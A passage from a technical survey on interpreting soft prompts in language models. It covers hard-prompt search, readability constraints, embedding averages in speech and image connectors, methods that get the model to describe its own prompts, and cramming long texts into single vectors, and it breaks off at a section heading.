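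Hard prompts did better than soft ones in an experiment with images. Wen and colleagues searched for eight tokens whose encoding in CLIP matched that of a given picture. They then gave the tokens to Stable Diffusion, which uses the same text encoder, and used a larger CLIP model to score how similar the generated image was to the original. On pictures from the web, the hard prompts from PEZ scored 0.697, compared with 0.408 for soft prompts of the same length. Soft prompts also scored lower on the other three image collections. They apparently matched the picture closely in CLIP without describing it in a way that the generator could use, as one would expect of an exploit. Restricting the search to words prevented this.

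### Readability as a training target

Patel and colleagues set two requirements for an interpretable prompt. One is that it be *faithful*, meaning that its nearest tokens capture what the vectors do. They propose measuring this by the distance between the vectors and the tokens, or by the difference in the model's outputs or task performance. These measures can give different results. Khashabi and colleagues' prompts would look faithful by distance, but replacing their vectors with the nearest tokens would destroy the performance. A prompt made of real tokens is perfectly faithful by all three measures.

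A prompt is *scrutable* if a person can understand its nearest tokens. Patel and colleagues approximate this by perplexity, computed with GPT-2 XL:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1, \dots, w_L) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

If the model gives each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity is lower for ordinary text than for random words. The team planned to add the perplexity, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the loss that PEZ minimizes.

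They never ran that version because PEZ itself failed. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, a small T5 model scored 38% both without a prompt and with PEZ, while the best soft prompt reached 62%. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a model would score about 38% by always answering "no" and about 62% by always answering "yes". The soft prompt may therefore only have switched the model from one answer to the other.

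The readability term did work with RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts. The team rewarded the network for prompts that had low perplexity and that made DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, accurate on SST-2.

| Tokens | Weight on perplexity | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | 0.01 | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
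| 5 | Perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 | 0 | 78% | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … |
| 15 | 0.01 | 69% | Site Site Site Manager Manager Manager … |
| 15 | Perplexity only | 50% | Options Info Info Info … |

The extra term lowered perplexity and reduced accuracy by about ten points, but the prompts were no easier to understand. They had more common English words, mostly from computing, and still no visible connection to film reviews. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and repetition is very predictable. Once "Site" has appeared twice, a language model gives a third "Site" a high probability. The optimization lowered perplexity through this kind of repetition, which did not make the prompts readable to a person.

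In a second task, rewriting reviews in another style, the term lowered perplexity but also reduced the content score by about 10%. Individual words became more recognizable ("description" instead of "Ggrated"), but the prompts as a whole remained unclear. When the term's weight was doubled, the optimizer only reduced perplexity and did not optimize for the task.

Patel and colleagues found a trade-off between perplexity and performance on very small models, and concluded that there is a "fundamental trade-off" between interpretability and performance. But low perplexity did not make their prompts understandable, so it remains unknown how much performance a readable prompt would lose. Wen and colleagues added a fluency term with a very small weight, which lowered accuracy on SST-2 by less than 0.1 points.

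### Weighted averages of words

A gentler constraint is to build each vector as a weighted sum of token embeddings. How much this restricts the vector depends on which weights are allowed. The three-token vocabulary from the first section, with good = (1, 0), bad = (−1, 0) and the = (0, 1), shows the difference:

| Weights | Vectors within reach | (0.3, 0.5) | (6, 5) | (0.9, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
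| A single 1, the rest 0 | The three tokens | No | No | No |
| Zero or more, adding up to 1 | The triangle between the tokens | Yes | No | No |
| Zero or more, with any total | The upper half of the plane | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any numbers | The whole plane | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the second row describes a true average. For example, (0.3, 0.5) is 40% "good", 10% "bad" and 50% "the". An average can never be longer than the longest token embedding, and it is usually shorter. The unweighted average of $n$ mutually perpendicular embeddings of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the average of 100 such embeddings is a tenth as long as each one.

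Ju and colleagues used the third kind of weights. They trained prompts of three vectors for BERT, an older Google language model, on three sets of reviews and one of news. In one version the vectors were free. In the other, each was a combination of up to 1,500 tokens that are frequent in the dataset. Averaged over the four datasets, the accuracies were:

| Training data | Free vectors | Combinations of tokens |
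|---|---|---|
| 50 examples per class | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| 100 examples per class | 78.6% | 79.4% |
| Full dataset | 89.2% | 85.4% |

The constraint seems to have prevented some overfitting when there were few examples, but it lowered performance by almost four points with the full data. A shortage of words is probably not the main reason for the drop, since combinations of only 500 tokens reached 84.7%. Ju and colleagues note that the weights are difficult to optimize.

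They also used weighted sums of token embeddings to interpret trained soft prompts. They looked for weights that bring the sum close to the learned vector and favor tokens that, used alone, make the model respond much as the vector does. When these sums replaced the vectors, accuracy averaged 71.5%, compared with 78.6% for the original prompts and 49.9% for the nearest tokens. But the sums' squared distance from the vectors was only 4% to 11% smaller than that of the nearest tokens. The sums worked better mainly because the method had selected tokens for their effect on the task, so each sum is more like a substitute prompt than a translation of the original.

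A test with known answers supports this reading. Ju and colleagues applied the method to prompts made of real words, where the correct interpretation gives all the weight to one token. "What" received 41% of the weight, "cat" 1.3%, and "exactly" only 0.9%, although its synonym "completely" received more than 20%. The team attributes the low weight for "cat" to the fact that the word does not help to classify film reviews.

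### Averages as a channel for speech and images

Some connectors turn speech or images into weighted averages of token embeddings and feed these to a language model. *LegoSLM* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses as weights the probabilities that a speech recognizer gives every token at each moment of a recording. *AlignVLM* (Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) computes similar weights for each patch of a scanned document. *LangBridge* (Liao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) combines 19,200 token embeddings to represent photographs. It calls its weights probabilities, but its formula has no step that makes them positive or makes them add up to 1, so the results may be only very loosely constrained to stay near real token embeddings.

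| Task | Averages or combinations | Free vectors |
|---|---|---|
| English speech, word errors (lower is better) | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Speech in eight languages, word errors | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| French speech to English text, BLEU (a translation score) | 25.8 | 9.7 |
| Nine document benchmarks, average score | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| Questions about photographs (GQA, on LLaMA3-8B) | 64.0 | 63.2 |

The constraint reduced performance very little here, and it helped a lot on translation and documents. On translation, the averages started with an advantage because the recognizer already produced the right words, whereas the free connector had to learn the correspondence from limited data. Averages were also less sensitive to disturbances. When Masry and colleagues added noise to the image features, the mean score fell by 1.7 points with their averaging connector and by 25.5 points with a free one. When Ma and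 colleagues plugged in a different speech encoder, the word error rate was 6.4% to 8.8% with the averages and over 160% with the free connector.

All three teams also trained the language model, which could therefore learn to interpret averages. A frozen model might do worse. The weights also don't have to reflect what the tokens mean. Masry and colleagues found that their model used punctuation marks to represent blank areas of the page. They also report that no token had an average weight above 1.2%, and infer that an image patch needs a mixture of many tokens. However, they averaged the weights over all patches of 100 documents, so the result would be spread over many tokens even if each patch used only one. The model did misread some rare words, such as "Gorden", which it read as "Garden".

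Liao and colleagues trained a connector with a small Qwen model, then reused it with LLaMA3-8B by applying the same weights to LLaMA's embeddings. On most tests, the reused connector matched or slightly beat one trained for LLaMA. By contrast, speech vectors failed to transfer in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, where nothing tied them to words. But Liao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA after the transfer, which may have fixed much of what the transfer broke.

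### Missing words or a harder search

A hard prompt may do worse than a soft one because no sequence of tokens has the same effect, or because the search misses a sequence that does. The second explanation is plausible because gradient descent works by small changes, and a token can only be replaced with a different token, not changed slightly.

PEZ seems to have failed on BoolQ because its search missed tokens that would have worked, since real words should be enough to tip a model toward "yes". The SST-2 results are ambiguous. Wen and colleagues also tested two other ways of searching for tokens, and all three methods scored between 87.6% and 88.3%. That could be the limit of what ten tokens can do on this model, but all three methods follow gradients measured at real tokens, so they may be missing better prompts for the same reason.

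The clearest evidence that tokens can be too limited comes from the coin-flip experiments by Genewein and colleagues. They tried every six-flip prompt and none matched the soft prompt, so a failed search cannot explain the gap. Weighted averages of the two tokens also fell short. However, a longer run of flips could in theory have conveyed the single coin's bias.

Ma and colleagues' speech results also show a loss that doesn't come from searching for tokens, because the recognizer supplies them. The error rate was 7.0% with only the most probable token at each moment, 5.8% with the top ten, and 5.6% with the top hundred. Keeping only one token discards the recognizer's uncertainty, which the language model can use to correct mistakes.

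Comparing a soft prompt with a few handwritten phrases cannot show which of the two explanations is right. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), for example, ordinary phrases changed some of a model's answers to logic puzzles, but their effects did not carry over to other cases the way those of learned soft prefixes did. The effects of an optimized phrase might have carried over in that way.

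A better test uses a target that some prompt of real tokens is known to produce. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) searched for five-token prompts that make a model output a given set of next-token probabilities. Soft prompts generally came closer than hard ones, and prompts that mixed learned vectors with real tokens improved as the share of learned vectors grew. Some of the targets were the probabilities that Llama 3.2 1B produces after a random string of tokens. That string is a hard prompt that produces the target exactly, so if the search allows prompts of the same length, any remaining error comes from the search. The paper used these targets only to show that they are easier to match than artificial ones. The same design would work for tasks. A researcher could give a model a written instruction, record its answers, and check whether PEZ can find a prompt that reproduces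 them.

An exhaustive search for the best one-token prompt is possible even on a real language model. Trying all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 on 200 examples takes about ten million short runs. If the best token were far worse than one trained vector, an incomplete search could not explain the gap. Comparing the vector with longer and longer hard prompts, though no longer exhaustively, would then help to show whether it does something that words cannot do at all or only has the effect of many words in one position.

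## Getting the model to describe a soft prompt

Training a prompt to stay near real words changes the prompt and often makes it worse. Another way to read a soft prompt is to leave its vectors unchanged and have the frozen model write a description of them, called a self-verbalization. The description can be much longer than the prompt, and the model processes all the vectors together, whereas nearest-token projection replaces them one at a time. But the vectors also affect how the model writes, so it can be hard to tell whether the model is describing the soft prompt or following it.

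### Moving the vectors into another prompt

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) introduced InSPEcT in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*. The method builds on Patchscopes, a framework for copying a model's internal vectors from one run into another.

1. Run the frozen model on a soft prompt of $n$ vectors and save the internal vectors at those $n$ positions in some layer $\ell$.
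2. Write a second prompt that lists a few unrelated tasks with their answer labels, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End the list with the letter "x" repeated $n$ times.
3. Run the model on this second prompt. In some layer $\ell^*$, replace the vectors at the "x" positions with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If the saved vectors act like a task description, the continuation should fit the list and describe the soft prompt's task.

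Ramati and colleagues trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for each of the classification tasks that Khashabi and colleagues had used, and saved copies at intervals during training. With LLaMA2-7B-Chat, one description of a prompt for film reviews (SST-2) was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". A description of a prompt for news topics (AGNews) was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?"

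The team scored each description by the share of answer labels it contained and by its word overlap with reference descriptions, ignoring common words such as "the". Four graduate students rated 218 descriptions, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the overlap score. The best descriptions contained every label and had an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9. Others were unclear, especially early in training.

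The labels are weaker evidence than they seem. Training on AGNews teaches a soft prompt to make the model output "World", "Sports", "Business" or "Technology", so these words may appear in any text that the model writes under its influence. When the team left out the example tasks, one AGNews prompt produced a long string of topics, starting with "World! Business! Technology!" and going on to fashion and gaming. That looks more like the prompt's usual output than like a description of it. However, a prompt for SST-2 made the model write about a reviewer's opinion of a movie, again without any example tasks. "Movie" is not an answer label, so the vectors may also have carried some information about the kind of text to classify. (The model could also have guessed it, since film reviews are a common place to find the words "positive" and "negative".)

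### Description quality and dataset biases

In all three models that Ramati and colleagues tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters, soft prompts that solved their task better generally got better descriptions. Longer prompts did too, perhaps because each vector had to hold less information. But the comparison includes copies of prompts saved early in training, when they had learned little to describe. It therefore shows that descriptions improve as a prompt learns its task, but not that a good description requires a good prompt.

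Ramati and colleagues also tested whether the model could describe how a soft prompt solves its task. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Some words in SNLI are known to occur much more often with one label than with the others, so a model can use them as shortcuts. The researchers replaced the list of example tasks with a question about which features the prompt uses for each label, and counted how often the answers contained words from a published list of these shortcuts. The count rose early in training, while the counts of common and randomly chosen words fell.

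They then checked whether the model actually relied on the words. For example, "outside" tends to go with implication. If 65% of the pairs containing "outside" are real implications and the model labels 70% of them as implications, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the description contained a shortcut word and centered on zero when it did not. In their statistical test, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 100 billion.

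That figure probably overstates the certainty of the result, because the measurements come from ten prompts, each tested at several stages of training, and so are not independent. Training could also have increased both the bias and the number of shortcut words without a direct link between them. Comparing prompts from the same stage of training would help rule this out. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which a description revealed something about a prompt that the prompt's stated task would not.

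Ramati and colleagues also tried a few accurate descriptions as ordinary text prompts, and these performed worse than the soft prompts. Accuracy fell from 90% to 75% on SST-2, from 96% to 62% on Subj (telling subjective from objective sentences), and from 95% to 8.4% on AGNews. Random guessing among the four AGNews topics would score 25%, so the model probably failed to answer with a topic in most cases. The AGNews description was just a list, "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment", with no instruction to choose.

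### A translator trained on thousands of soft prompts

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (May 2026), three researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute trained a separate model to describe soft prompts. It started as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that the soft prompts were for. Using small additions to its weights, they trained it to take the vectors of a soft prompt as input and write the corresponding task description.

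Training the translator requires many soft prompts with known descriptions. The team had another language model generate 5,500 small classification datasets. Each has five related labels (for example, music, films, books, art and software) and 100 sentences per label. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on each dataset, then trained the translator on 90% of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

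On the test prompts, the translator found 80% of the correct labels and InSPEcT found none. For a prompt that sorts sentences by musical instrument, the translation was "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo", which contains all five labels and three others. InSPEcT only repeated one of its own example tasks, about telling Shakespeare from Marlowe.

InSPEcT might have done better on the 5,500 datasets with a different pair of layers for each prompt. Most pairs produce nonsense, so the team tried all 1,024 on a sample of the datasets and used the best one for every test prompt. But someone who doesn't know a prompt's task can't easily tell which pair is right for it. On new soft prompts for the five datasets from the original study, InSPEcT did find every label for SST-2, AGNews and Subj, along with 60% of the labels for SST-5 and 16% for TREC.

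The translator's 80% may also overstate how much it reads from the vectors. All the labels in a dataset are related, so a translator that detects "piano" can guess "violin" and "guitar". The extra "harp, cello, banjo" look like such guesses. But guessing does not explain everything, because the translation of a dataset with the labels GPS, lidar, braille, sonar and radar was "model, google, braille, echolocation, sonar". It missed three labels but included "braille", the hardest to guess from the others.

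The translator also worked on soft prompts that performed poorly, which is evidence against a close link between a prompt's accuracy and the quality of its description. A prompt for distinguishing pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow was only 41% accurate, yet its translation named all five. The team suggests that such a prompt may contain the right instructions but the model is too weak to follow them.

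The team trained a second translator on a more varied set of 539 tasks, including summarization, translation and question writing. To test its descriptions, they gave them to the frozen model as text prompts for 96 other tasks and scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the descriptions scored 0.22, so the descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions. For each task, the team had generated ten descriptions and picked the one that did best on training examples. Without this selection, the translator's descriptions scored 0.18.

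In a separate check, the human-written task descriptions scored only about 0.24, so even a perfect copy of them would have kept only about a third of the soft prompts' performance. The loss of the other 68% therefore doesn't show that it cannot be put into words. Part of the gap may come from the format of the answers. If the correct answer is "A" and the model writes "The answer is A", only one of its four words matches, and the overlap score is 0.4 instead of 1. A soft prompt can learn from its training examples to produce the bare letter, while many written descriptions don't specify the format.

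Fluent descriptions can also be wrong. The second translator described the SST-5 prompt, which rates film reviews, as one that sorts messages into invitations, retweets and information. For Subj, it named both labels correctly but said the texts were Amazon food reviews, when they are about films. InSPEcT's failures are usually obvious because the text is garbled. The translator's failures lack this sign because it learned to write plausible task descriptions.

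### New words and plug-in evaluation

InSPEcT and the translator both work on ordinary soft prompts, which are placed before the text. A neologism is a single new word inside a sentence, so one can ask the model what it means. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposed such words as a way for people and models to refer to concepts that only one of them has. In the October 2025 study of neologism learning, Hewitt and colleagues then tested neologisms for seven concepts with the small model Gemma 3 4B.

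The training data for each concept consisted of 700 questions, each with an added request such as "Give me a ___ answer", where the new word filled the gap. Each question came with two responses, one that showed the concept and the model's default response. Training made the response that showed the concept more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the default. The new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding of either "accurate" or "single".

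The team then asked the model about the word and tested the answers by plug-in evaluation. This means replacing the new word with its description and measuring how much of the behavior remains. They scored both by the share of the gap they closed between the model's default behavior and the training responses:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{default score}}{\text{training score} - \text{default score}}$$

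| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, a much better result than the translator's. But the tasks were easier, because most of the concepts have a simple name in English and the model could already be brief or flatter someone.

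The long descriptions also came only partly from Gemma. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma 12 questions, wrote the first few words of each answer, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turn the transcripts into one instruction. Gemini could draw on how Gemma behaved while answering as well as what it wrote about the new word. When asked what responses the flattery word stands for, Gemma wrongly described "a deliberate, almost robotic, and often overly formal way of speaking". But it praised the user heavily elsewhere in the transcripts, and Gemini's instruction was to open with a warm compliment. That instruction closed 100% of the gap, although it seems to be based more on Gemma's behavior than on its description. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

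Plug-in evaluation also depends on how well the score measures the behavior, as the word for wrong answers shows. Gemma described the word's meaning quite sensibly, as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". But the final instruction was to produce random words, strings of characters and incomplete sentences, while the training responses were meant to be factually wrong or flawed answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the training responses 7.6 out of 10 for wrongness. The instruction's result of 127% corresponds to a higher rating, about 9.3, perhaps because it produced a different kind of bad answer.

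Negation provides better evidence that the model treats these vectors as words. Hewitt and colleagues put "not" in front of five of the new words, which they had not trained in negative sentences. The words closed 75% of the gap on average in other differently worded requests, but only 24% after "not". A vector that forced a behavior regardless of context would not have had a weaker effect after "not".

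The new words could also stand for a concept with no obvious name. One stood for responses that are more probable than a reference answer under a Gemini model. Gemma gave such responses 67% of the time when the request contained the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead.

### Machine-only synonyms

Some descriptions seem unrelated to the behavior but still produce it. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. They found the first one when they prompted Gemma for synonyms of the word that produces one-sentence answers. Gemma's response incorrectly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then listed synonyms including "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

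The team tried asking Gemma to "Give me a lack answer". Its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap to the training responses. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma ended its answer with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4.

"Lack" may be less alien than it looks, since a person might also take a "lack answer" to be one with something missing. Not every odd word in that position shortened Gemma's answers. "Record", another synonym that Gemma had offered for the new word, left the average at 42.8 sentences. Other odd words might still have shortened Gemini's answers, so a similar comparison would be useful there. Both models come from Google, so the transfer may also depend on similar training.

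Other synonyms come from the word where training started. The "like" word started at "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for short answers started at "accurate" and got the synonyms "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". These shortened the answers, but "accurate" alone closed 27% of the gap, so part of the effect was there before training. Self-verbalization can therefore fail by returning the starting point, as nearest-token projection does. Plug-in scores should be compared with the starting word's score as well as with the model's default behavior.

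### Training inside a sentence

If neologisms are easier to describe because they occupy a place in a sentence, putting ordinary soft prompts in a sentence should make them easier to describe too. Maher tested this in *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a preliminary study posted on a personal website in April 2026. It compares two ways of training a four-vector soft prompt for Gemma 3 4B. One puts the vectors in front of the user's message, as usual. The other puts them inside a short instruction such as "Be ___", "Act ___" or "You should ___", which varies during training so that the vectors do not depend on one wording.

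The first target was the model's behavior under the instruction "Be concise." The usual prompt closed 97% of the gap in next-token probabilities, and the framed one closed 99%. When asked what the usual prompt meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite." and "You asked me to summarize your initial instruction in a concise way." For the framed prompt, it answered "Be concise."

With prompts trained to make the model reply in Spanish, all of the model's descriptions of the usual prompt were in Spanish, so it was following the prompt while trying to describe it. It described the framed prompt in English, as "Speak in Spanish."

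Maher also looked inside the model with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a large collection:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Most $z_i$ are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, for example texts about brevity. The reconstruction error measures the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. These autoencoders were trained on vectors that ordinary text produces, so a large error suggests that $x$ is unlike those vectors.

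In layer 17, near the middle of the model, the error for the usual "concise" prompt was about 50 times that for random real tokens. Framing brought it back toward the normal level. The features also matched those of the written instruction better:

| Target | Features active for the written instruction | Shared by the usual prompt | Shared by the framed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | 532 | 5 | 36 |
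| Answer in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |

The five shared features of the usual "concise" prompt mostly detected noise and anomalies. The framed prompt also activated features for conciseness, length and the phrase "the short answer is".

This bears on whether soft prompts are compressed instructions or exploits. Two prompts with almost the same effect on the output can work through very different internal vectors, one set unlike those of ordinary text and the other closer to them. The training method may affect which kind a prompt uses, at least for an instruction this simple. But the framed prompt activated only 7% of the instruction's features while reproducing nearly all of its behavior. Either most of those features have little to do with being concise, or the prompt gets the same result partly through a different mechanism.

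Some of the match may also come from the frame. "Be ___" and "Be concise." share a word and a grammatical structure, and one feature that appeared with framing detects the position of a verb in a command. Testing an untrained vector in the same frame would show how much of the overlap this explains. The usual prompt for Spanish had a much smaller reconstruction error than the one for "concise", but the model still failed to describe it in English. Unfamiliar internal vectors are therefore not the only reason self-verbalization fails.

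Maher created a third target with a steering vector instead of a written instruction. Adding this fixed direction to the model's internal vectors made it write brooding literary prose. The framed prompt closed 66% of the gap and the usual one 76%, so framing reduced performance here. Descriptions of the framed prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos." Ballard was a novelist with a fitting style, but Iaeb Jagthos does not exist. The model may make up a name when no accurate phrase is available, and a plug-in test could show whether that name has any effect.

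### Descriptions that need the original context

Asking a model directly what a soft prompt means can fail badly. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the September 2026 study of object-finding prompts, the vision-language model usually just returned the blank space from which training had started.

They concluded that the vectors have meaning only in the setting where they were trained. They kept the soft prompt in place and asked the model to describe the objects in each training image, rather than asking about the prompt itself. They then condensed these descriptions into one written instruction and tested it without the soft prompt. The instruction averaged a detection score of 12.5 out of 100 over 20 datasets, matching the best dedicated method of searching for text prompts.

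But when the team repeated the procedure without the soft prompt, the resulting instruction scored 12.2, so the learned vectors added only 0.3 points. They raised the score on ten datasets by an average of 1.9 points and lowered it on the other ten by an average of 1.4. Training results vary considerably from run to run, so the 0.3-point difference could easily be noise. Nearly all of the 12.5 came from having the model look at the images and write about them, and without this control it would have looked like a successful translation of the soft prompt.

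A smaller experiment in the same study gives better evidence that context matters. The team trained ten-vector soft prompts to make a text model add or multiply the numbers that followed, with no written instruction. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. It often named the operation correctly when the question also included numbers, as in training. For an addition prompt followed by 53 and 93, it wrote "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" The same numbers could be added or multiplied, so the model had to get the operation from the soft prompt.

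Even then, a prompt's accuracy did not predict how well the model described it. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers produced the correct answer 96% of the time, but the model described it wrongly more often than any other prompt, as a task of continuing a sequence.

### What a correct description proves

Suppose the model correctly names an unseen task when describing a soft prompt, and neither the question nor the starting vectors gave the task away. Some of the prompt's content must then be recoverable as text, because the frozen weights contain no record of which task the prompt learned. This rules out the strongest version of the exploit view, which holds that a soft prompt has no content that words can express. The prompt may still work partly through content that the description leaves out.

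Ramati and colleagues examined SST-5 prompts whose descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", leaving out "great" and "terrible". The team saw the omission as a clue to why the prompts performed poorly, and the prompts did confuse neighboring grades. But the prompts still made the model label 43% of the terrible reviews as "terrible", an answer that a user relying on the description would not have expected.

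Tests on another model also showed that the descriptions had lost content. After transfer to Qwen3.5-9B, the vision-language soft prompts did better than the written instructions derived from them on 18 of 20 datasets, and by 2.3 points on average over all 20. This is unexpected, because both models can read the same text but may not share an embedding space.

A translator trained on task descriptions would probably produce "rank résumés by qualifications" for both a fair and a biased version of the résumé-ranking prompt that Khashabi and colleagues imagined. The Worcester team acknowledges that its translator learned what a task is, not how a prompt solves it. The team proposes training on tasks made up of known smaller steps, so that the correct translation would list the steps. InSPEcT's question about features comes closer to what an auditor would need, but it can only suggest biases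 to check, because a prompt may have a bias that the answer doesn't mention.

A plug-in test can miss the same bias if it reports only an average, so researchers should also examine the inputs on which the soft prompt and its description disagree. Ramati and colleagues suggest also testing cause and effect by editing a description, converting it back into vectors, and checking whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

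## Soft prompts that reproduce arbitrary text

When a soft prompt makes a model give the right answer, the answer may come from the model's weights or from the prompt itself. A correct description of the prompt is not enough to tell which. "Name the author's birthplace" could describe a prompt that makes the model retrieve the birthplace from its weights, or one that contains the birthplace. Anyone who uses soft prompts to find out what information the weights store has to tell these cases apart. To measure how much information a prompt can supply, researchers have trained prompts to reproduce text that the model cannot have learned, such as a list of random words.

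### Cramming a text into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, put a single vector $e$ in front of a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and adjusted it to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cram}}(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid e, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

while the model stayed frozen. This is the prompt-tuning loss with one text as the entire dataset. Each text needs its own vector and up to 5,000 updates. Afterwards, the model should be able to write out the text from the vector alone.

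The size of a soft prompt vector limits how much arbitrary text it can encode. Each input vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from the vocabulary of 128,256 takes $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits, so one vector can specify at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens, even if the model could use every bit.

Kuratov and colleagues reached 1,568 tokens on passages from books. They also tried fan fiction published after the models' training had ended, and random words drawn from a list of 100,000. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

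| Text | Longest text reproduced (tokens) | Extra tokens predicted correctly | Bits supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The last column compares the model's uncertainty with and without the vector. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, it is missing 3 bits of information, since $\log_2 8 = 3$. If the probability is 1/2, it is missing only 1 bit. The number of bits the vector supplied is the total missing over the whole text without the vector, minus the total missing with it.

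That number was between 4,500 and 4,900 bits for every text, or about 7% of what the vector could hold in principle. Random words are harder to predict than a story, so the same number of bits covers only about half as many tokens of them. Soft prompts reproduced the new fan fiction as well as the books, so the model was probably not relying on memorized passages.

Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16. Cramming does not save disk space, though, because the vector takes up more bits than the plain text.

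A list of random words expresses no concept the model could have learned, so the vectors must supply the content. They resemble the lookup tables in the transformer that Petrov and colleagues constructed, except that nobody designed Llama's weights to decode such vectors.

### Why 99% accuracy can produce the wrong text

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced once the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly, although they call the compression lossless. They measured accuracy with teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct text up to each position, whatever it predicted earlier. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so one wrong token changes the input for all later ones.

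In one set of runs with 1,568-token texts on Llama-3.1-8B, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that accuracy was 99.1% with teacher forcing but 0.4% in free generation. With teacher forcing, there were about 14 errors per text, which included the first and second tokens in all 50 texts. The model has little or no preceding text to help it predict these tokens, and each is only one of 1,568 terms in the loss. When the team tripled the weight of both tokens in the loss, the first was wrong in only 28% of the texts, but the second was still wrong in 96%.

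In another set of runs, accuracy averaged 99.96% with teacher forcing and 40% in free generation. The standard deviation in free generation was almost 49 points, so the model must have reproduced some texts nearly in full and others hardly at all.

The team's own method, progressive cramming, lengthens the text one token at a time.

1. Train the vector until the model predicts the first token of the text.
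2. Add the next token to the target. Starting from the vector just found, train until the model predicts every token so far.
3. Repeat step 2 until a new token would take more than 1,000 updates, or the whole text more than 10,000.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this method reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error under teacher forcing, with a standard deviation of 380 across texts. On the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B, the average was 335. Restricting each vector to a 256-dimensional slice of the embedding space, fitted along with the vector, raised the averages to 1,697 and 957. A restriction cannot add solutions, so the unrestricted search must have missed some, and capacity figures like these are lower bounds.

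In free generation, the model got only about 68% to 70% of the tokens right. The paper's main results list this accuracy as perfect too, but an appendix corrects them. Training on a token stopped as soon as its score was barely above the second-highest score. Free generation adds the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can reverse such a small lead. When the team required a lead of 2 points in the model's raw scores, accuracy in free generation rose to 97.1%, but the average length fell to 1,251 tokens. A version that also gave extra weight to tokens with too small a lead reached 100% with 588 tokens. Tarasov and colleagues prefer to make generation use exactly the same calculation as training, which does not reduce the length.

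### What a crammed vector contains

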